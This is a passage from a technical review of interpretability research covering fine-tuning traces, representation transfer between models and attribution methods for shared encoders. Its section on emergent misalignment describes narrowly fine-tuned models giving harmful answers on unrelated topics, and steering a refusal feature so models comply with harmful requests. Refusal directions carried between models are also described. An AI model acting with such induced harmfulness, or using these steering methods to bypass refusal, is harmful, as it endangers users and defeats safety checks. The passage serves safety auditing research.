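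This suggests that explanations should hold best when the fine-tuning data have little to do with what is being explained, but evidence from real networks is limited. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of image categories, one pair after another, and its accuracy on earlier pairs fell. They then built new classifiers from the features' current directions, which should have restored accuracy if the features had only moved. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but only marginally for the others, so fading was probably the main cause. Features in earlier layers gained capacity during the same training, contrary to previous reports that early layers stay stable.

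### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can alter a model's activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this in 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or, in one case, a preference for cats.

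The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. At each position, they subtracted the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts. To interpret this average difference, they inserted it into a short prompt to see which words it made the model predict, and they added it to the model's activations while it generated text. The method needs neither a dictionary nor the fine-tuning data.

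For a model trained on false baking facts, the most likely words included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to promote high-growth stocks.

To measure how informative the traces were, the researchers gave them to a language-model agent that had to work out what each model had been trained for. With the traces and five prompts to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts but no traces. Finer details were harder to identify, and the agents gave a largely complete description for 30% of models with the traces and 1% without them.

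The traces remained readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the base model from before chat training, and the agent did about as well as before. The difference between these models combines the effects of chat training and the narrow training that followed it, but the effects of the narrow training dominated.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models then did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two did better on ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal had been interfering there. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that any replacement tended to harm it.

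Mixing other text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the training purpose. But it also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

Ordinary chat training left few or no traces, and models adapted to a broader specialist field fell in between. Chat training may still change a model considerably, because an average over thousands of texts shows only the shift they have in common, and changes that depend on the input can cancel out. Ying and colleagues found that post-training separated sycophantic lying from other kinds of falsehood, a change that an average difference on web text would be unlikely to show.

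Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models come from the same four families as the 33 here, so the method may have succeeded partly because these models have unusually strong traces. Minder and colleagues warn against treating such models as stand-ins for broadly trained ones.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour, as well as its activations, on unrelated tasks. In the most worrying form, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to give harmful answers to questions on other subjects. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. An application developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on the task it was trained for could therefore miss the harm.

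Turner, Soligo and their colleagues later reproduced the effect in smaller models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Other groups have used these models to look for the cause of the effect. Kassem and colleagues applied Delta-Crosscoder to six of them and found two features that influenced behaviour.

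Adding the direction of the first feature made the fine-tuned models give more harmful answers, and subtracting it made them give fewer. The feature was most active on several kinds of harmful material, including risky investments, cryptocurrency speculation and exploitative role-play. In models trained on bad medical advice, strengthening the feature often produced reckless financial suggestions in response to unrelated prompts.

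The same direction also made the original models, which had not had the harmful training, give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present but normally inactive. This agrees with the wrapper account of Jain and colleagues. It also agrees with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which found such directions in models before and after fine-tuning. If their conclusion is right, narrow training makes a general pattern of harmful behaviour easier to trigger, which would explain why the harm spreads beyond the training subject.

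Steering supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the original model's later layers can turn the direction into harmful text, but not that the original model ever uses the direction without steering. Steering also induced harmful answers in the original models more strongly than it suppressed them in the fine-tuned ones, so the direction is probably not the only cause of harmful answers.

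The second feature controlled refusal. Strengthening it made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse even harmless requests, while weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. So training on bad advice had affected a safety mechanism, even though the training was not about refusal. Auditors who looked only for features about medicine or finance would have missed this.

The cause is easier to find in some models than in others trained on the same data. The standard crosscoders and the design with designated shared features succeeded on the three Qwen models and failed on the three Llama models. Minder and colleagues' agent, using only the average activation differences and no prompts of its own, recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models. A comparison that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe, unless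 the same method has already detected a similar change in the same kind of model.

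## Moving interpretability tools between separately trained models

Models trained separately, unlike a fine-tuned copy and its original, can represent the same property in unrelated directions, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions. A probe or steering direction from one model therefore needs to be translated before it can work in another, and translation is possible only if the two models represent inputs in similar ways.

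### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that large models are converging on the same representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

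They measured convergence by comparing neighbours. For each input, they found the k inputs with the most similar representations in each model and computed the share that the two lists had in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave one a picture and the other its caption. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so most neighbours differed. This was still far above chance, which is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs.

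Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with the number of dimensions even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also inflates scores for deeper models, because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

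Comparisons among language models show the opposite. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement on the overall pattern of distances and weaker agreement on neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such disagreements to the different criteria researchers use for alignment. The original trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, according to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), but vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind.

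### Fitting a map between two models

A more direct test is to move a tool to another model and see whether it still works. This builds on model stitching, in which a simple learned layer connects the first part of one network to the last part of another. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single such layer could closely match early image networks that had the same design but were trained from different random starts.

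To carry a direction from model A to model B, researchers typically proceed as follows:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record one activation per prompt in each. Subtract each model's average, and store the results as the rows of X (for A) and Y (for B).
2. Fit a linear map by ridge regression, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. This minimises the squared error in predicting Y from X, plus a penalty λ on large weights.
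3. Multiply the direction δ from A by the map to get δW, a direction in B.
4. Rescale δW and use it in B.

The prompts need no labels. A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the averages cancel and the map from A to B is enough. A probe needs a different rule, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. To use A's probe w on an activation h from B, one first maps h back into A, using a matrix M and a constant b:

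w · (Mh + b) = (Mᵀw) · h + w · b.

The carried probe is therefore Mᵀw, which uses the map from B to A. Ridge maps in the two directions are not inverses of each other, so the two rules generally give different vectors.

### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

The largest test so far is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They carried three tools, each based on a difference between average activations:

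- The refusal direction is the average for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. The researchers added it to the target's activations on harmless prompts and counted how often the target refused.
- The correctness direction is the average for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, from 50 labelled questions. It selects the highest-scoring answer to questions from ARC, a school science benchmark, or TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.
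- The sentiment probe separates positive from negative film reviews.

They compared each carried tool with one built in the target from labelled data:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀).

Here E is the refusal rate or the accuracy, and E₀ is its value without the tool. Llama-3.1-8B answers 34% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly without the tool and 78% with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that reached 70% would have a recovery of 36/44, or 82%. The researchers left out targets whose own tool had little effect, because the denominator of R would be close to zero.

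The table gives average recovery, except for sentiment, where it gives accuracy. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5% accuracy. "Task prompts" are unlabelled texts of the kind the tool works on, such as questions with candidate answers.

| Data used to fit the map | Refusal on harmless prompts | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
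| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other data sets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random direction carried by the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The random control shows that not just any vector of the same length would work. Its score on ARC is so negative because a random direction makes the answers almost random, while the target models were already right 52 to 64% of the time. Random directions that had not passed through a map did no better.

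The data used to fit the map mattered more than the choice of models. With task prompts, refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and between model families, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked in a 70-billion-parameter one. The exception was ARC, where the two smallest source models transferred less reliably than the others.

Refusal required few task prompts, as 16 harmful and 16 harmless ones raised average recovery to 102%, although the weakest of 500 runs reached only 44%. On ARC, recovery rose from 43% with 10 questions to 88% with 200. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by an answer, so a map fitted on questions alone had little relevant data.

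Transferring a tool does not always save work. A refusal direction built in the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, so the successful transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism but has little practical value. For correctness, the best direction the researchers found in the target without labels did worse on ARC than using no tool. The transferred direction did about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. A developer who can label that many could just as easily build the tool in the target, but transfer is more attractive when labelling requires scarce expertise.

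### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how much of a tool lies in directions along which the map's data vary. They define the coverage score as

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

If the squared variation of the data along a principal direction sums to s, S multiplies the tool's component in that direction by s/(s + λ). S keeps nearly all of the component when s is much larger than λ, and removes it when s is zero.

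Suppose the map's data vary only along the first of two axes, and vary strongly there compared with λ. A tool δ = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. Its first component survives, but its second disappears because the regression had no data from which to learn where the second axis of A lies in B. This leaves (0.6, 0), so the coverage is 0.6.

If the two models correspond linearly on both the map's data and the tool's prompts, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one satisfies

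sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, a coverage of 0.6 allows an angle of up to 53 degrees, and a coverage of 0.995 allows less than 6. The refusal direction had an average coverage of 0.46 with the arithmetic map, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with task prompts. Runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the refusal effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

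These cut-offs do not apply to other tools. With ordinary questions, coverage was similar for ARC (0.58) and TruthfulQA (0.64), but recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA. Coverage also did not predict which pairs of models would do well with the same map (correlation −0.05 for refusal). To predict this, the researchers put mapped activations into the target model and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Choosing the source model with the smallest change raised refusal recovery with ordinary questions from 54% to 67%. The best source chosen in hindsight gave 80%.

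Coverage also explains an earlier failure. In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), maps trained on one domain failed on another in all 20 pairings of models, which the study took as a sign that models represent different kinds of reasoning in separate geometries. Armstrong and colleagues found the same failure in their own models, where a map fitted on one domain had an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative value means that the map predicted worse than the domain's average activation. But a single map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost as well as nine separate maps. One linear map can therefore work for every domain included in its training data. Such maps still extrapolate badly to new domains, with those fitted on eight domains averaging −0.62 on the ninth.

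General data can be enough to fit a map between models if the data happen to vary in the right ways. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) transferred emotion directions between vision-language models using maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs. The maps even transferred directions derived from text, though mapping did not help every pair of models.

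### Mapped directions that did no better than random ones

Syed (2026) reported a less favourable result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. In each model, subtracting the average change in activations reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four, random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

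Directions carried over from another model also reduced the number, by 13 to 46 answers in six of the twelve pairings. But in all six, a random or perpendicular direction of the same length produced at least half that reduction, so there is no good evidence that the effect depended on which way the carried directions pointed.

The vectors' length may explain much of this. The targets in these six pairings were the three models in which random directions had done almost nothing at the native direction's strength. The carried vectors were therefore probably longer than the native ones, and long enough to disrupt the model whichever way they pointed. A disrupted model may also write less code, which would count as an improvement. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving carried and native directions the same length. Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, which may have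 poorly covered spaces with more than a thousand dimensions. Nobody has yet repeated Syed's experiment with equal lengths and more data.

### Shared information that models hardly use

A tool can also transfer without showing how the target model reaches its answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so even the evidence that the models share information is modest.

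Removing the information that the probes used changed only 1.5% of answers, and 5.5% in a second test with more questions. The models may hold the same information elsewhere, or the probes may have found something that accompanies correct answers without causing them. The same uncertainty applies to Armstrong and colleagues' correctness and sentiment tools, which they used only to read activations. Their third tool, a refusal direction carried over from another model, did change the target model's behaviour.

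Usama and Chang also suggest that explanations of how models process input should transfer better than explanations of late-layer reasoning. Across 14 models, average CKA was 0.875 before the layer where correctness first became predictable and 0.274 after it. This drop needs replication, because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, and Armstrong and colleagues measured 0.76 at the final layer. Untrained models were also more similar to each other than trained ones were (0.864 against 0.612), so a high CKA may not reflect anything the models learned.

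### Carrying a whole feature dictionary

An SAE is much more expensive to train than a single direction, so reusing one would save more. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between a small and a large model, with an extra penalty if mapping an activation there and back changed it. Let the map from large to small be z ↦ Dz + d, and the map from small to large z ↦ Uz + u. Mapping down, applying the small model's SAE and mapping back up is equivalent to a new SAE for the large model, with these weights:

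- encoder W_e D, with constant W_e d + b_e
- decoder U W_d, with constant U b_d + u.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) transferred from the small model was better than a random one but much worse than one trained on the large model. When transferred from the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to the one with 9 billion, it left 21 to 42% of the variance in activations unexplained. One reason is that its features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has.

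The carried SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. In a pair of Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, starting from it took 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, including the computation used to fit the maps. This reduction depends on already having an SAE for the small model.

Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A feature's role could also change. One feature in GPT-2 Small switches off an attention head by drawing the head's attention to the start of the text. After the transfer it did the same to a head in GPT-2 Medium, but Chen and colleagues also saw it activate attention there, which an explanation written for the small model would not have covered.

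All these pairs came from the same model family and used the same tokens. Armstrong and colleagues compared models from different families but did not test SAEs or circuits.

Tools that describe activations in words have transferred only partly, even within a model family. *VERS* (2026) used linear maps to apply an explainer trained on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to larger Qwen3 models. Activations rebuilt from its descriptions kept 33 to 39% of the variance in the larger models, compared with 63% in the model it was trained on. The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. In contrast, a single steering direction that shortened the models' reasoning worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters.

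## Explaining a shared encoder before any task is chosen

Many vision and medical applications share only the first part of a model. An encoder φ turns an image x into a vector φ(x), its embedding. Each application t then adds a small head h_t that turns the embedding into an answer, h_t(φ(x)). Developers usually explain such an answer with an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to it. For images, they draw the scores as a heatmap.

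A heatmap explains one output of one head, so it may not hold for another application of the same encoder. Label-free attribution explains the embedding, so it does not depend on a head and can be used before a task is chosen.

### Different heatmaps from one encoder

The simplest head is linear. Like a linear probe, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. For many attribution methods, as Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, point out, the head's heatmap is then the same weighted sum of the heatmaps for the individual numbers:

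A(h_t) = Σ_k w_tk A(φ_k).

The maps A(φ_k) depend only on the encoder, but the weights w_tk depend on the task, so two tasks can have different heatmaps for the same image that are both correct. Suppose that in a photograph of an angler, φ₁ responds to the fish and φ₂ to the person's face. A head that identifies fish might have the weights (1, 0.1), and its heatmap would lie mostly on the fish. A head that detects people might have the weights (0, 1), and its heatmap would lie entirely on the face.

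Heatmaps can differ even between heads that always give the same probabilities. Classifiers usually convert the class scores y_c into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(y_c) / Σ_k exp(y_k). Adding one vector Δ to the weights of every class adds the same amount, Δ · φ(x), to every score, which cancels in the softmax. But each class's heatmap then includes the heatmap for Δ · φ(x). Gairola and colleagues compared two such heads on a grid of images from different classes. The share of a class's positive attribution that fell on that class's image was 65.7% for one head and 11.9% for the other.

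Ordinary training gives these two heads the same loss. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so shifting all the scores equally changes the loss. With one attribution method, training the head this way raised the share of attribution on the correct image from 52% to 92% for the DINO encoder and from 19% to 51% for CLIP. The choice of loss mattered more than how the encoder had been trained, although a few attribution methods did not improve consistently. Explaining the difference between two class scores should also help, since Δ cancels.

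Part of a heatmap can still carry over to a new task. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, placed two digits side by side and trained a small network to read the left one. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head to read the right one. When the digits were unrelated, the original network's heatmaps almost ignored the right half. The new head's heatmaps included the right digit but kept most of the attribution on the left one, which was useless for the new task, probably because the head could only reweight what the encoder had already computed.

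### Attribution without a label

Attribution methods need a single number to explain, but an embedding can contain hundreds. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solved this by comparing the embedding with itself. They keep φ(x) fixed, treat a second copy of the image, x̃, as the input, and explain

g(x̃) = φ(x) · φ(x̃)

at the point x̃ = x. The result is the heatmap Σ_k φ_k(x) A(φ_k), in which the most active parts of the embedding count most. If a method's scores normally add up to the output, they here add up to the squared length of the embedding, minus a constant.

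This label-free heatmap is the same as that of a linear head whose weights equal φ(x), and it shows what dominates the embedding. Real heads have other weights, so a particular head may depend on something that contributes little to the embedding.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the method on three small encoders. Masking the highest-scoring parts of an input changed the embedding much more than masking random parts. They also trained four encoders on the same handwritten digits, one each to reconstruct images, remove noise, fill in missing parts and classify the digit. Heatmaps from different encoders correlated at only 0.31 to 0.44, about as much as maps of where two people look in the same picture. Label-free explanations of one encoder are therefore a poor guide to another, even when both learned from the same images.

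### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a heatmap by working backwards through a network:

1. Set the relevance of the output equal to its value.
2. For each neuron k, calculate the contribution of every neuron j in the layer below, z_jk = a_j w_jk, where a_j is the activation of j and w_jk is the weight between them.
3. Divide the relevance of k among these neurons in proportion to their contributions, so that j receives R_k · z_jk / Σ_i z_ik.
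4. Add up what each neuron receives, and repeat for the next layer down until the relevance reaches the pixels.

If a neuron has relevance 8 and receives contributions of 3 and 1, the two neurons below it get 6 and 2. Total relevance stays the same at each layer, as long as the network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). A common variant emphasizes positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ · max(w, 0), which tends to make the heatmaps less noisy.

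### Splitting a similarity score with BiLRP

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to the similarity of two images, φ(x) · φ(x′). Two images are similar because something in one matches something in the other, so their method, BiLRP, gives a score to each pair of features, one from each image. With a prime marking the neurons of the second image, the rule is

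R_jj′ = Σ_kk′ R_kk′ · z_jk z_j′k′ / Σ_ii′ z_ik z_i′k′.

A pair scores highly if both of its neurons are active and contribute to pairs in the next layer that are themselves relevant.

A large network has too many pairs of neurons to apply this rule directly. The same result comes from running ordinary LRP on each image once for every dimension m of the embedding, then combining the maps:

BiLRP = Σ_m LRP(φ_m, x) ⊗ LRP(φ_m, x′).

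The symbol ⊗ multiplies every score in the first map by every score in the second. Eberle and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 100 dimensions to save time, so each pair of images needs 200 LRP runs. They proved that in networks without bias terms, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

For example, the embeddings (2, 1) and (3, 0.5) have a similarity of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5. The first dimension contributes 6, or 92%. Suppose LRP traces 1.8 of the first image's 2 and 2.7 of the second image's 3 to printed text, and the second dimension does not respond to text. Pairs of text regions, one from each image, then account for 1.8 × 2.7 = 4.86, or 75% of the similarity. If both images are X-rays of patients with the same disease, the encoder correctly rates them as similar, but mostly because of the printed text.

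BiLRP can also suggest how well an encoder will suit a new task. Eberle and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier, using pairs of face photographs. Similarity in the top layer came mostly from the eyes or nose, while similarity in a middle layer drew on more of the face. They suspected that the top layer had lost details needed to recognise people. A classifier trying to identify 605 people was right 19% of the time with the top layer and 62% with the middle one. On a second set of faces, accuracy was 75% with the top layer and 92% with the middle one. On illustrations from early astronomy books it was 96% and 98%, so the narrower focus did not always matter much. Researchers have since used BiLRP on text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

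### Clever Hans effects in shared encoders

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. In a single-task model, such a flaw affects one application. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws in encoders that many applications could share (*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025). The detailed results described here come from their 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

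#### Text on chest X-rays

The medical test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. The researchers combined two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), predated the pandemic and supplied 2,597 images without COVID-19. The other, hosted on GitHub, came from many sources and supplied 342 images with COVID-19 and 193 without. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear head to detect COVID-19.

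The head had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly, but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images. BiLRP showed that similarities between COVID-positive images came largely from text and other annotations on the scans. This analysis did not require diagnoses or image sources, so a developer could have run it before training the head.

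The head was a support vector machine, whose output can be written as

f(x) = Σ_i α_i φ(x) · φ(x_i) + θ,

where the x_i are training images and θ is a constant. The encoder determines the similarities, and training on the task determines the weights α_i. If the similarities depend on text, the head is likely to depend on it too. Ordinary LRP heatmaps of the head supported this. Negative predictions relied on marks in the upper right corner that were typical of NIH images, and the negative GitHub images had different marks.

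The encoder made an image's source easy to detect, but the head's training data also made the source useful for predicting the label, because every positive image came from GitHub and most negative training images came from NIH. On the test set, a rule that called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have scored about 82%. The 40% is also imprecise, because the test set had only 25 negative GitHub images. With about ten errors among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

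#### Logos and people in photographs

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general image encoders (CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) and a supervised one, all with the same architecture. CLIP learns from captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar embeddings to two altered crops of the same image. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish.

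CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. In photographs of people holding fish, CLIP focused on the people's faces, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins focused on their bodies. To see whether this affected accuracy, the researchers added a similar logo to every truck image. They also tested the fish classifiers on photographs with people, reweighted so that a person's presence was less of a clue to the species.

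| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo result is convincing. Adding a logo hurt only CLIP, the encoder whose explanations had highlighted it. On these images, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks mistaken for garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

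The fish result is less clear. SimCLR did about as badly on photographs without people as on those with them, so only Barlow Twins shows a loss of accuracy specific to photographs with people. The kinds of mistake still support the explanation for both encoders. In more than 70% of their mistakes on photographs with people, the wrong answer was one of the six species most often photographed with a person, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder.

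Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match crops by the person rather than the fish. Text and faces in an image help CLIP match it with its caption. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

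A similar problem appeared in factory inspection, where PatchCore detects defects by comparing image patches in the embedding space of a fixed pretrained encoder. Switching to a better resizing method, which removed fine pixel noise, lowered PatchCore's F1 score (a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms) from 0.92 to 0.85. The F1 score of a simpler detector that compared pixels directly fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and LRP traced part of that detector's defect scores to the noise. Blurring the images before training and testing raised the F1 scores under the new method to 0.96 and 0.93. The tests covered only five of 15 product types, chosen because the simpler detector had done well on them.

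### Repairing the encoder or each head

To make CLIP less dependent on text, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. A feature map is one channel of a layer's output, with an activation for each position in the image.

| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks, logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
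| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten maps eliminated almost all the damage from the logo without hurting performance on the original images. They argue that repairing an encoder this way is better than correcting each head, because every new application would otherwise need its own correction. Developers of those applications may not know about the flaw, and a provider may take a long time to release a new encoder. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every specialised model built on it.

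The experiments do not show that a flaw will affect every application. A head can give little weight to text if using text does not improve its predictions on the training data. The researchers tested the repair on only one encoder, one task and one kind of artificial logo, and did not report whether it helped PubMedCLIP on X-rays.

More importantly, another application may need the feature that a repair removes. The text in a photographer's logo is a distraction, but text is useful for reading road signs or finding a product by its label. Even when telling the eight kinds of truck apart, the writing on a police van is reasonable evidence. Removing 20 maps lowered accuracy, which shows that such a repair can also remove something useful. Changing the encoder may also disrupt existing applications, because their heads were fitted to the old embeddings.

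Correcting a head leaves text available to other tasks, but neither that nor removing feature maps can recover information that the encoder has lost. If SimCLR barely represents the details that distinguish two fish, the encoder needs further training. Repairing the encoder therefore makes the most sense when it has lost useful information, or when the unwanted feature is irrelevant to every likely application. Scanner noise and the traces that hospitals leave in pathology slides might be such features. Because some tasks may need text, the provider of a general image encoder could offer a repaired version alongside the original.

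### Salient features and learned features

All of this assumes that attribution reveals what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Feature salience*, using photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on data in which a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For a second group, the watermark appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it didn't help identify the animal. The third group's training data had no watermarks.

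The first group learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC was 0.92 on similar data but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, while the second group scored about 0.89 on both. Yet the heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, typically gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue or merely common in training explained only 2 to 3%.

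A simple edge detector, which does not use the model, produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed how brightness was encoded, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly highlight what stands out in an image.

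Their test has limits. They used absolute values, which hide whether a heatmap marks the watermark as evidence for or against a dog. They also tested only one type of network with default settings. They did not test BiLRP, but it multiplies LRP maps together, so it could well have the same problem.

The logo experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues is less open to this objection. The logo was equally visible to every encoder, but the explanations highlighted it only for CLIP, and adding it to other images substantially reduced accuracy only for CLIP. The X-ray finding has weaker support, because the researchers did not report covering the text on the scans and testing the head again. The difference in accuracy between the two sources shows that the source mattered, but the cause could have been something other than text.

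### Heatmaps before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a heatmap even when the answer stays the same. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, first with a frozen encoder and then with some of its layers unfrozen. They compared heatmaps from before and after the second stage on 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. The table shows the overlap, which is the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once.

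| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are attribution methods that weight a layer's feature maps by gradients, and which network appears most stable depends on which method is used. For COVID-19 images in InceptionV3, the overlap was 0.72 with one method and 0.40 with the other. A claim that an explanation survived fine-tuning is therefore incomplete without the name of the attribution method. The network matters too, since ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods.

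These overlaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much two runs of the same training would differ. High overlap is also weak evidence that a network still uses the same information. If heatmaps mostly highlight what stands out in an image, as Clark and colleagues found, two heatmaps of the same X-ray will overlap regardless of what the networks have learned.

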